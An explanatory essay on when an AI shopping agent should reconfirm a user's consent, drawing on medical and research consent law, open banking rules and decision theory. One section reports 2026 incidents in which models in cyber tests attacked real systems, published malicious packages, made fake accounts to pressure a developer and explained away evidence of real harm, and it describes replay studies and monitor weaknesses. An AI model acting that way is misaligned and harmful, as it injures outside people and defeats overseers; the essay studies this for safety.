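The average also leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm. If the airline refunds cancelled flights, Ana gets her $420 back, but she still misses the conference. If a website leaks her passport details, nobody can make them secret again. An agent should therefore ask at a lower probability of harm when the harm is harder to undo.

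McLellan also estimated the baby's weight for the wrong date. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. Her estimate was 3.9 kilograms, but that was for a birth at 38 weeks, and she had planned this one for five days later. She accepted in court that an estimate for the planned day would have been above 4 kilograms. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. An assistant could make a similar mistake by checking on Friday that the airline's planes are leaving on time, when the strike is two weeks away. It should estimate the risk for the day the harm would occur.

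### When research participants decide again

Montgomery's risk existed before she agreed to the birth plan. Medical researchers more often face Ana's situation, because a trial can last for years and a new danger may emerge after people join.

Under the US rule on research consent, 45 CFR 46.116, a consent form should, where appropriate, promise that researchers will tell participants about "significant new findings" that may relate to their willingness to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant" or specify how to share the findings. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, offered guidance in *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020). The guidance reserves the term "re-consent" for a complete new consent process that replaces the first one. Researchers can often do less, such as adding a page to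 the form or explaining the news in person and recording that they did so. The committee recommends the suitable method that burdens the participant least.

The table adds rough counterparts for Ana's flight.

| News during a trial | What the guidance suggests | Counterpart for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The trial will recruit more people, or raises its upper age limit from 60 to 70 | No need to tell existing participants | The airline adds a second flight that day |
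| Follow-up will last longer, or participants will have more visits for low-risk data collection | Tell them; in some cases, continuing to attend shows that they still agree | The flight will leave ten minutes earlier |
| Researchers find a significant new risk | Tell them promptly, and consider whether they should consent again | The cabin crew will strike that day |

Ana's silence is weaker evidence of agreement than a participant's attendance. A participant who hears about a change and then travels to the clinic has done something that suggests she agrees. If Ana doesn't answer a message about the strike, she may not have seen it.

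The international good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), sets a similar standard. It comes from ICH, through which medicines regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, and it takes effect for trials in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to the law firm Sidley (2025). Researchers must tell participants in good time about anything that may be relevant to their willingness to continue, and document that participants are still willing. They must also assess whether full re-consent is necessary, for example when safety concerns emerge. That depends partly on the stage of the trial, because some news matters only to people who haven't joined yet. Similarly, if Ana's assistant had already bought the ticket, news of the strike would help her plan but could no longer affect the decision to buy.

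ICH allows researchers to depart from the approved plan to remove an immediate hazard, but they must report the departure promptly. An agent can likewise pause a risky task without waiting for permission, as long as pausing is safe, and tell the user afterwards.

### What participants want

In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, a 2015 survey, volunteers first considered giving their DNA and medical information for research on a serious "Disease A". They then said whether researchers could use their DNA in later studies without contacting them again.

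| Later study | Would allow it without being contacted |
|---|---|
| Same researcher, same disease | 58% |
| Same researcher, different disease | 44% |
| Different researcher, same disease | 31% |
| Different researcher, different disease | 26% |

A change of researcher mattered more to the survey's respondents than a change of disease. About three in five wanted to sign a new form if a different researcher took over, whichever disease the study was about. This gives some support for treating a new seller as a serious change even when the product is the same. But the survey was about new uses of DNA, so it is only indirect evidence about new dangers.

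People may also want fewer questions in practice than they say they do. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, a review of re-consent in long-running studies, reports that participants were generally more restrictive when answering hypothetically than when actually asked. In one study it covers, people were "perplexed" at being asked again because they thought they had already agreed.

The kind of study also matters. *Patients’ beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials* (2017) describes a survey about first consent in which some respondents could choose between signing a form and receiving only a general notice. For a drug trial, 31% preferred the notice, compared with 45% for a trial of when to take a dose. Most of them therefore wanted to decide explicitly even for the trial of dose timing.

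Offering more choices at the start can reduce the number of later questions. Of the 24 people interviewed for *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* (2017), 21 stressed the importance of sound initial consent. They suggested replacing one broad consent with a menu on which participants could record their preferences and exceptions. They also saw re-consent as a way to renew their cooperation with the researchers, so a menu wouldn't replace it entirely. Ana's record could include a line such as "Ask me about anything that could make me miss my talk."

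### When the danger was supposed to be imaginary

In 2026, several AI models had permission to carry out attacks that were supposed to be harmless because the targets were fictional. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each happened during a test in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find secret information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The assumption behind the permission, that the models could not reach real systems, was therefore false from the start.

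In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database.

The model had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed each result the model had received, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence only three times, about 1% of the time. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real. At one point it reasoned that publishing the package in the real library would be wrong, then decided the library was probably simulated and carried on.

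Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence:

- Stronger signs of a real system, added just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before.
- A flat statement that the target was live on the public internet always stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do so.
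- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, the figure was 40%.

The last result suggests repeating an agent's limits right before a risky step, since models can stop following a limit they obeyed a few steps earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

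In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures by models that believed their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

### The UK institute's replays

A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, in July 2026. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that this time the internet connection was deliberate. The model was therefore allowed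 to use the internet, but not to attack the people it found there.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that the software site was probably "genuinely real". It nevertheless treated the developers as part of the test. It had corrected one premise without reconsidering another that depended on it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full technical report, describes replays in a simulated environment. The researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four pieces added, the model more often than not answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every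 replay, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. Many models also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human developer who uses such assistants would be expected to have one. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

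In a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this apparent improvement was real, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Both the researchers and Anthropic studied cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has instructions to attack something, so the results are weak evidence of how often a shopping assistant would explain away a risk.

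They do show that a model's correct answer about a risk may not affect what it does next. Ana's assistant could explain that a strike might ruin her trip and still buy the ticket. A developer can have a separate model assess new risks and block the payment until Ana answers. That model should work from the evidence, such as the airline's announcement and Ana's record, rather than the assistant's account of it. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

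### Risks to other people

The attack would have wronged the security company even if Anthropic had known about the open connection and told Mythos 5 to carry on. Anthropic could consent to risks to its own computers, but not on anyone else's behalf. Asking the principal again is therefore the wrong response when a new risk falls on other people. The agent should stop unless those people agree to the risk or have no right to object to it.

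That last condition is necessary because almost everything people do puts someone else at slight risk. If Ana takes a taxi to the airport, she slightly increases the danger to cyclists, but nobody thinks she needs their consent. The law and ordinary practice allow some such risks if people take reasonable care. Other people's permission also has limits. A developer who invites strangers to suggest changes to a public software project hasn't given them permission to submit malicious code or deceive him with fake accounts.

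Ordinary purchases can raise the same problem. Suppose Ana has also asked her assistant to book a seat for her colleague Ben, who gave her his passport details for the booking. On Thursday the airline reports that intruders have been reading its customers' data. SACHRP lists a data breach as an example of significant new information in research, and it is surely significant here. Ana can still choose to enter her own details, but Ben has to decide about his. If the assistant can't reach him, it can book her seat and leave his for later.

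The assistant should still tell Ana about a risk to someone else, because she may be able to warn Ben and can call off the whole task. But her approval doesn't settle whether the assistant may go ahead.

### Too many warnings

A long list of new risks can hide the important one. If a message to Ana covers possible fog, a change of aircraft, the airline's new privacy notice, roadworks near the airport, the strike and a rise in baggage fees, she has technically been warned about the strike but could easily miss it.

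This is a good objection to telling people everything, which Montgomery's test doesn't require. Kerr and Reed wrote that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", or by routinely demanding a signature. ICH asks researchers to avoid unnecessary length and complexity, and to mark new information clearly in any revised consent form. The assistant should therefore put the strike first, explain how it affects the trip and leave out the roadworks. It can keep the minor items in a list that Ana can open to check whether it is filtering out things that matter to her.

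Kerr and Reed allow a patient who would rather not know the risks to decline a discussion of them. Ana can likewise tell the assistant to stop mentioning strikes, but she can't waive warnings on Ben's behalf.

McLellan had a different worry, that patients would give a small risk too much weight and choose badly, as people sometimes do. But the judges treated her belief that women would change their minds as further evidence that the risk was material. She was free to explain why she recommended a vaginal birth, but not to secure that choice by withholding the risk. The company behind Ana's assistant may have a worse motive for silence, since it could lose a commission if she cancels. If its data show that many users abandon a booking when they hear about a strike, that is a strong reason to tell them.

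### The airline strike

The strike is a material risk because it falls on the day of Ana's flight and could make her miss a one-time event. She may also have a good alternative, such as a train, that she will lose if she waits until the airline cancels. The assistant should therefore ask her before it pays.

A useful message might read: "Cabin crew plan to strike on the day you fly. Your flight is still scheduled, but I'd guess there's a one in five chance it will be cancelled and a one in ten chance you'd miss the conference. You'd get a refund if they cancel. Shall I buy it anyway, or look at trains?" If the figures are guesses, the assistant should say so.

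The answer changes with the details:

| What the assistant learns | What it should do |
|---|---|
| On Monday, Ana wrote that she knew about the strike and wanted the ticket anyway | Buy |
| The union has called off the strike | Buy |
| The union may hold a vote on a strike, with no date set | Usually buy, unless Ana has said that she can't risk a delay |
| Only baggage handlers will strike, and Ana is taking a small bag on board | Buy, and mention it afterwards |
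| The strike will end the night before she flies | Ask if the airline expects delays to continue into the next day |
| The strike on her date has grown from a few hours to the whole day since she accepted it | Ask again |

The last row differs from the first because Ana accepted a smaller risk than the one she now faces. SACHRP lists increased risks, along with new ones, among the most common reasons for going back to participants. Ana's reply about a strike of a few hours doesn't show that she would accept one that lasts all day.

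## Has too much time passed?

Suppose Ana's employer takes ten days to confirm her leave. The fare is still $420, the conference is still in person, and nobody is planning a strike. Every premise in her record is still true, but she gave her approval on Monday of last week and hasn't mentioned the trip since.

Time alone doesn't end an approval, but a longer wait gives circumstances more time to change, including ones the assistant can't look up. Ana may have booked a seat herself or lost interest.

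### Three ways to limit an approval

Existing rules on permission and consent take three approaches to time:

| Approach | Example | When the permission stops counting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Apps that read British bank accounts in the background | 90 days after the customer last confirmed it |
| Reasonable time | Agency law's older rule on lapse of time; consent under EU data protection law | When it has lasted longer than the circumstances justify |
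| No limit unless something changes | Medical consent in England | When the patient withdraws it, or a change calls for a new decision |

Under the English Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009), a patient's valid consent generally lasts indefinitely unless she withdraws it. If new information appears, such as evidence of a risk or another treatment option, the healthcare team should tell her and confirm that she still agrees. The team may also need to seek consent again if her condition changes significantly, because the likely benefits and risks may have changed too.

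The department considers it good practice to confirm that a patient still wants the treatment if she consented a significant time ago, even when there is nothing new to tell her. It doesn't say how long a "significant" time is.

Older consent can also be better. The department recommends asking for consent well before a major procedure, when there is time for questions, because a patient first asked just before it starts may feel vulnerable, and her agreement may be open to doubt. Ana's decision on Monday, made with the conference programme in front of her, might likewise reflect what she wants better than a hurried tap on her phone between meetings.

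The Department of Health issued this edition as an interim measure, but it is still on the government's website. Its advice on which risks to mention predates *Montgomery* and is out of date. Its advice on how long consent lasts still fits the GMC's current guidance, under which doctors should talk to the patient again just before treatment.

Indefinite consent is safe in surgery because the surgeon normally sees the patient on the day and can ask whether she still consents. Ana's assistant might buy the ticket at three in the morning, so if her approval has no time limit, she might not hear about the purchase before it happens.

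The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is closer to the reasonable-time approach. It sets no time limit on a person's consent to the use of her data. How long consent lasts depends on the context, what she agreed to and what she would expect. Consent stops being valid if the use of the data changes considerably, and good practice is to refresh it at suitable intervals.

This approach adapts well to different tasks. A reasonable time for buying silver may be a few hours, while Mrs Ransom's agent took more than five years to sell her land. But an agent can't be sure when a reasonable time has run out, and a judge may not decide until after the money is gone. A fixed date is cruder, but Ana can see it in advance and ordinary code can enforce it.

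*Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary from the European Data Protection Board, includes the rules that silence and inactivity don't count as consent and that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Silence is handled the same way under Ana's record when a permission comes up for renewal, so the assistant must not buy if she doesn't reply.

### Ninety days in open banking

Open banking lets people share their bank data with other companies, for example with a budgeting app that collects transactions from several accounts. British customers originally had to prove their identity to each of their banks every 90 days to keep an app connected.

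The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these companies, decided in November 2021 to replace that check. Customers would instead reconfirm their consent with the app, according to *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021), a notice from OBIE, the body that sets open banking standards. The change took effect on 26 March 2022. OBIE's *FCA updates guidance on 90-day Strong Customer Authentication* (2022) says apps could wait until 30 September to start asking, as long as customers kept proving their identity to the bank in the meantime.

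The current rule, Article 36(6) of the FCA's *Common and secure open standards of communication* (2021), lets an app fetch a customer's data in the background only if she has confirmed within the previous 90 days that she still consents. The condition doesn't apply when she is actively asking for the data, since her request shows that she wants it. A companion rule, in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, lets the bank skip its own identity check after the app's first access, provided the app sees only balances and the last 90 days of transactions.

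The FCA kept the number of days but changed what had to be confirmed, from the customer's identity to her consent. Logging in to a bank proves that the customer is the account holder, but it is weak evidence that she still wants a budgeting app to read her transactions. AI agents can also confuse identity with consent. A fingerprint at the checkout shows that Ana is holding the phone, but the assistant also needs to check whether she still wants to go to the conference.

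The EU, where the rule came from, kept the identity check at the bank and doubled the interval to 180 days. Regulators who started from the same rule now use different periods, so a developer shouldn't treat either as a natural lifetime for consent.

Open banking also shows that long-lasting permission can be combined with regular checks. OBIE tells apps to show customers a list of their consents, which may be for one use, for a set period or without an end date. In another version of that guidance, OBIE recommends showing when the customer first agreed and when she last refreshed her access. The three-monthly question about Ana's train pass follows the same pattern.

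The 90-day rule was still in the FCA's handbook in July 2026, but it may be removed. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) repeats the government's commitment to start revoking the regulations on customer authentication, so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. It cites a review that found the existing standards had reduced fraud but made payments burdensome for customers. It also asks whether the rules on consent to payments need updating for AI agents. The deadline for replies was 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* (2026).

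Ninety days would be far too long to rely on Ana's flight approval. An app that reads her transactions for a month too long invades her privacy, but it can't spend her money as an agent booking her flight can. Her approval also covers one flight on a particular date, and most of that flight's value to her depends on plans that could change within weeks.

### Refusing treatment in advance

Asking again is impossible if the person can no longer answer. Adults in England and Wales can refuse a particular treatment in advance, in case they later lose the capacity to decide. According to the Department of Health's summary, the person must be at least 18, have capacity when she decides, and make clear which treatments she is refusing. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be written, signed and witnessed, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk.

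A valid and applicable refusal has the same force as one she makes on the spot, and doctors who ignore it may face prosecution or a civil claim. It has no expiry date. But section 25(4)(c) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides that it doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing two things about the present circumstances:

- she did not anticipate them when she made the decision;
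- they would have affected her decision if she had.

A change can override an earlier decision only if the person didn't foresee it and it would have altered the decision. Suppose a woman refuses an operation because it usually leaves patients unable to speak, and surgeons later develop a version that doesn't. Her refusal may no longer apply if she hadn't foreseen this, but it still applies if she wrote "even if the technique improves". She may not have foreseen the hospital's move to a new building either, but that would hardly have changed her decision, so her refusal still applies.

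*HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a case from before the Act, shows how a refusal can lapse without anyone cancelling it. About two years earlier, a young woman had signed a document refusing blood transfusions because she was a Jehovah's Witness. She later became engaged to a Muslim man, promised to convert to his faith and stopped attending Jehovah's Witness meetings. Then she became critically ill and could not speak for herself. Her father asked the High Court to let doctors give her blood.

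Mr Justice Munby did so, even though the document provided that it would stay in force until she revoked it in writing. He held that people can't bind themselves in that way. Anyone who relied on the old refusal had to prove that it still stood, and any doubt had to be resolved in favour of keeping her alive. The change in her religious commitments undermined the document, which would have been much stronger if she had kept the same faith for those two years.

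The doubt favoured treatment because death is irreversible. For Ana's non-refundable ticket, the same reasoning favours waiting.

An agent should be careful about applying section 25(4)(c) to a user's own prohibitions. Suppose Ana told her assistant two years ago never to book a certain airline because it had lost her suitcase, and a better-run company has since bought that airline. She didn't anticipate the takeover, and it might well change her mind. But when an advance refusal no longer applies, doctors have a legal power to treat the patient in her best interests, and Ana's assistant has no similar power. If her ban looks out of date, the assistant should ask her about it and follow it until she answers.

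### How long preferences last

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed studies that asked people more than once which treatments they would want near the end of life. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. That is fairly stable for such difficult questions, but a substantial minority of answers could still change.

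The review also found that preferences to go without a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive one. This gives some support for letting a user's prohibitions last longer than her permissions, which is also safer if the assistant is wrong.

The other finding counts against the approach that sets no time limit unless something changes. In the nine studies that covered changes in patients' health, the reviewers found no consistent link between those changes and changes in preference. People sometimes revised their answers without any observable event. An assistant that watches only for events would miss such changes of mind, which is another reason for the expiry date in Ana's record.

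Some of the apparent changes may be noise, because people can answer the same hypothetical question differently on two days without having reconsidered it. Choices about dying are also weak evidence about how people choose flights. The review is best read as evidence that preferences can drift without a visible cause, and a developer can't use it to decide how many days an agent should rely on earlier consent.

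### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple model shows how quickly information can go out of date. Suppose a fact changes at random about once every three days, and is equally likely to change at any moment. Divide a wait of *t* days into *n* short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − *t*/(3*n*), so the chance of no change in any of them is about

(1 − *t*/(3*n*))ⁿ

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*t*/3).

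| Time since the last check | Chance that the fact is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 72% |
| 3 days | 37% |
| 4 days (Monday to Friday) | 26% |
| 7 days | 10% |
| 10 days | 4% |

If the assistant wants to keep the chance of a change at or below 10%, it needs 1 − e^(−*t*/3) ≤ 0.1. This gives *t* ≤ −3 ln 0.9, or about 0.316 days, so it would have to check again within about 7.6 hours. If it checked only every three days, the average time between changes, there would be a 63% chance that the fact had changed by the time of each check.

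Taken alone, these figures make Ana's approval look almost worthless after ten days. But facts change at different rates, and many changes don't matter to her. If only one change in twenty matters, the rate of changes that matter is one-twentieth of the overall rate. The next table uses made-up but plausible numbers:

| Fact | Average time between changes | Share of changes that matter to Ana | Chance of a change that matters within ten days |
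|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 3 days | 1 in 20 | 15% |
| Departure time | 60 days | 1 in 4 | 4% |
| Conference dates or format | 365 days | All | 3% |

The fare has a 96% chance of changing within ten days, but only a 15% chance of changing in a way that would affect her decision. If the three facts change independently, the chance that at least one changes in a way that matters is about 21%. To keep that chance below 10%, the agent would need to check every four and a half days.

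Real changes aren't evenly spread over time either. Organisers tend to announce bad news around deadlines, and fares often climb as departure approaches. A conference that is still in person on the morning it opens is very unlikely to move online that day, however long ago the assistant last checked. Some changes are also later reversed. A developer with records of past fares should use them rather than the formula.

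The model is more useful for setting an expiry date. Just before paying, the assistant should check every fact it can look up anyway, so it doesn't matter how old its earlier information about those facts is. But the longer it waits, the greater the chance of a change it can't see, mostly in Ana's plans and wishes.

Her recorded approval lasts a week. That limit is right if she accepts a 10% chance that something unseen has changed her mind by then, and if such changes happen about once every 66 days (7 ÷ 0.105). Nobody has measured how often they happen for flights. The company behind the assistant could estimate this from how often users say no when asked to reconfirm an old approval after nothing visible has changed.

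### Whether models notice that time has passed

An assistant also has to recognise when its information is old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios. In each conversation, an assistant has already looked something up or carried out a task, and the user then asks a related question. The assistant can answer from what it already has or use a tool to check again.

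The researchers made three versions of each conversation, which differed only in the time before the last question. The longest gap was typically about three hours for fast-changing subjects such as share prices, three days for things like hotel rooms, and three months for slow-changing ones such as airline baggage rules. At least five people judged each version. They clearly favoured one response in 3,016 of the 5,592 cases, and the researchers tested the models only on those. In the other cases, almost half the total, the judges were unsure or divided.

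The score averages how often a model checked again when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always checks gets 50%, the same as one that guesses. The best of the 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

The timestamps made most models check more often, both when people thought a check was necessary and when they didn't. The models also checked more in conversations with more messages, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. They seem to have used the number of messages as a rough measure of how much time had passed. That would be a serious weakness in Ana's case, because her conversation may contain only four messages over ten days.

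Difficulty with date arithmetic explains little of this. When the researchers stated the elapsed time outright, most models did no better, and the rest improved by at most four percentage points. The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models suggests that they rarely considered the dates they were given, since they mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies:

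- A general reminder that the environment might change, and to be aware of the time elapsed, had little or no effect.
- Detailed instructions with example rules for different time gaps helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, but did little for most of the others.
- Further training on people's preferences produced large gains in five small open models, including on scenarios that were not in the training data.

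The second result matches Nakayashiki's finding that, for outdated notes, a specific instruction works better than a vague one. The third suggests that developers can fix the problem, although the researchers trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

All 18 models are now old, so the 65% ceiling is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. The closest newer evidence is Santos-Grueiro's experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always used the status tool and Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually didn't. But the experiment didn't vary how long the models had waited, so we can't tell from it whether any of them judges elapsed time as people do.

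Ana's assistant doesn't need to depend on the answer. Ordinary code can store the date of each approval and each lookup, calculate their ages and compare them with preset limits. TicToc's grouping of fast, medium and slow subjects is a reasonable starting point for those limits. The model then handles what needs judgement, such as what to tell Ana when a limit has passed.

### Ana's ten days

Ana's record expires at midnight on the Monday after she approved the flight. Ten days after her approval, the record has been expired for three days, so the assistant shouldn't buy the ticket even though every premise still holds. An expiry date, like a price ceiling, is useful only if the assistant sticks to it. But expiry doesn't mean Ana has refused. She has already chosen the flight and considered the price, so one short question is enough to renew her approval.

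The answer is less clear if she set no date and said only "book it once my leave is confirmed". She presumably expected to wait for her employer's reply, and ten days is not unusual for a slow office. Her approval has probably not lapsed if the conference is four months away. But if it was two weeks away when she approved the flight, most of the time for planning the trip has gone, and she may well have made other arrangements.

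Her actions since then matter more than the exact number of days. If she asked the assistant about hotels near the venue yesterday, that is fresh evidence that she still wants to go. But if she has accepted a dinner invitation at home for the same evening, the assistant has good reason to doubt that, even if her approval is only a day old.

Without either kind of evidence, the assistant should message her before buying, even though it could defend the purchase as made within a reasonable time. The ticket is non-refundable, and a reply would take her a few seconds.

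The agent could also have avoided the problem by asking before the approval ran out. On the Sunday, it might have written: "Your employer hasn't confirmed your leave yet, and your approval for the $420 flight ends tomorrow night. Do you want me to keep it open for another week?"

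## Choosing whether to proceed, ask or stop

Once the assistant knows what has changed, it can buy the ticket, ask Ana, or drop the task. It must not buy the ticket if she has withdrawn her approval or if the purchase would break a limit she set. More often, it thinks she would probably still agree but can't be sure, and has to decide whether it is unsure enough to ask her.

### When a question is worth asking

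The choice depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that Ana would now refuse (in the discussion of agency law, *p* was the chance that she would agree);
- *L*, her loss if the assistant makes a purchase she doesn't want;
- *V*, her gain from a purchase she does want, after paying for it;
- *c*, the cost to her of an interruption;
- *d*, the chance that the opportunity disappears while the assistant waits for her answer.

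If the assistant buys at once, the average result for Ana is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. If it asks, she can refuse an unwanted purchase, but a wanted one goes through only if the fare is still available. The average result is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*V* − *c*. Asking gives the better result when

*pL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*dV*

The left side is the average loss that a question prevents, and the right side is the loss caused by the interruption plus the average benefit lost by waiting.

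Suppose Ana said only "for $420" and the fare is $455. Let *L* = $455, *V* = $150, *c* = $3 and *d* = 0.2. If the probability *p* that she would refuse is 10%, the left side is $45.50 and the right side is $30, so the assistant should ask. If *p* is 2%, the sides are $9.10 and $32.40, so it should buy the ticket. The two sides are equal when *p* = (*c* + *dV*)/(*L* + *dV*), or about 6.8%.

These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on two of them. The table shows how likely a refusal has to be before asking is better than buying. For the refundable ticket, *L* is $10 to account for the trouble of cancelling.

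| Chance of losing the fare while waiting | Non-refundable ticket | Refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 6.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.7% | 91.8% |

Setting *L* at $455 assumes that an unwanted ticket would be worthless to Ana. If she would refuse only because the trip is worth $440 to her, buying the ticket costs her $15, and a 10% chance of losing $15 doesn't justify a message. The main reason to ask about the $455 fare is therefore that she may no longer want to go at all.

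Dropping the task without asking is rarely right. Asking is better if (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*V* exceeds *c*, which on these figures is true as long as the chance of refusal, *p*, is below 97.5%. Even after the conference moves online, when *p* might be 95%, asking is worth $6 on average and costs $3.

The formula applies the *value of information*, a standard idea in decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate this value before deciding whether to question a user. In one task, the agent saw which flights a traveller had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict the next choice. Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons.

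Dong and colleagues used two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and relied on the models' own estimates of what the user wanted. That is risky here because, in the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, models tended to reason towards whatever conclusion let them continue. A developer can get a safer estimate of *p* from records of how often users refuse after similar changes.

### Consent is a right as well as a cost

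The formula treats Ana's refusal as one cost among several, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose the trip is worth $5,000 to her if she wants it, the fare has an even chance of disappearing, and there is an 80% chance that she would refuse. The formula then gives $364 against buying and $503 in favour, so it supports buying a ticket that the assistant believes she would turn down.

That can't be right, because it is her money and she doesn't have to show that refusing is worth more than the benefit she gives up. Williams could not have justified operating on Mohr's left ear by calculating that the average patient would gain from it.

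The usual reply is that the formula applies only when the approval is open to interpretation. "For $420" may or may not cover $455, so the assistant is interpreting those words whether it buys or asks. If Ana said "at most $420", or has since written "don't book the flight", there is nothing to interpret and the size of *V* is irrelevant.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the $5,000 example could also start from a vague approval. Agency law supplies the missing condition, that an agent needs a reasonable belief that the principal wants the act done. The assistant should therefore work in this order:

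1. If Ana has withdrawn the approval, stop. If it has expired, or the act would exceed an express limit, don't act without a new answer from her. If the act needs someone else's consent, get that too.
2. If the assistant can't reasonably believe that she would agree, ask.
3. Otherwise, use the formula to decide whether the remaining doubt is worth a question.

Ordinary code can handle most of the first step. A developer might set the limit for the second step at a 10% chance of refusal.

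If the assistant asked whenever it had any doubt about Ana's consent, it would ask every time, because *p* is never quite zero. Ana delegated the booking to avoid that.

Her right also makes some questions worth asking even when the answer is almost certain. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. An answer can therefore matter because it changes what the agent is authorised to do. For example, if the fare is $5 above Ana's ceiling, the assistant may be 99% sure that she would pay it, but it lacks permission until she says so.

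### What to put in the request

A request for re-consent should remind Ana what she approved, tell her what has changed, list her options and give the deadline. For the $610 fare it might read:

"On Monday you approved this flight for up to $480 so you could attend the conference in person. The airline now charges $610, non-refundable. I can buy it at that price, look for another flight or a train, or drop the trip. The airline is holding the fare until 6 pm. If I don't hear from you, I won't buy it."

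The options should separate "not at this price" from "forget the trip", because the assistant can't tell from a bare "no" to $610 whether to keep looking. Agents commonly look for another way to reach the goal after a refusal, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that this can feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim of the action rather than to the particular step.

Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent may do something that would otherwise breach its duty of loyalty if the principal consents. When asking for consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every material fact that it knows, has reason to know or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. It may leave out facts that the principal has indicated they already know or don't want to know. The consent must concern either a specific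 act or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

The section applies directly when the company behind the assistant has an interest in Ana's answer. If a seller is paying that company a commission, the assistant has to tell Ana about the commission and any cheaper offer it has found for the same seat. The section is only an analogy for ordinary changes, but it is a good one, because Ana's yes is weak evidence of what she wants if she doesn't know the important facts.

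An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests how much the content of a request matters. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken the user's original instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
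| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

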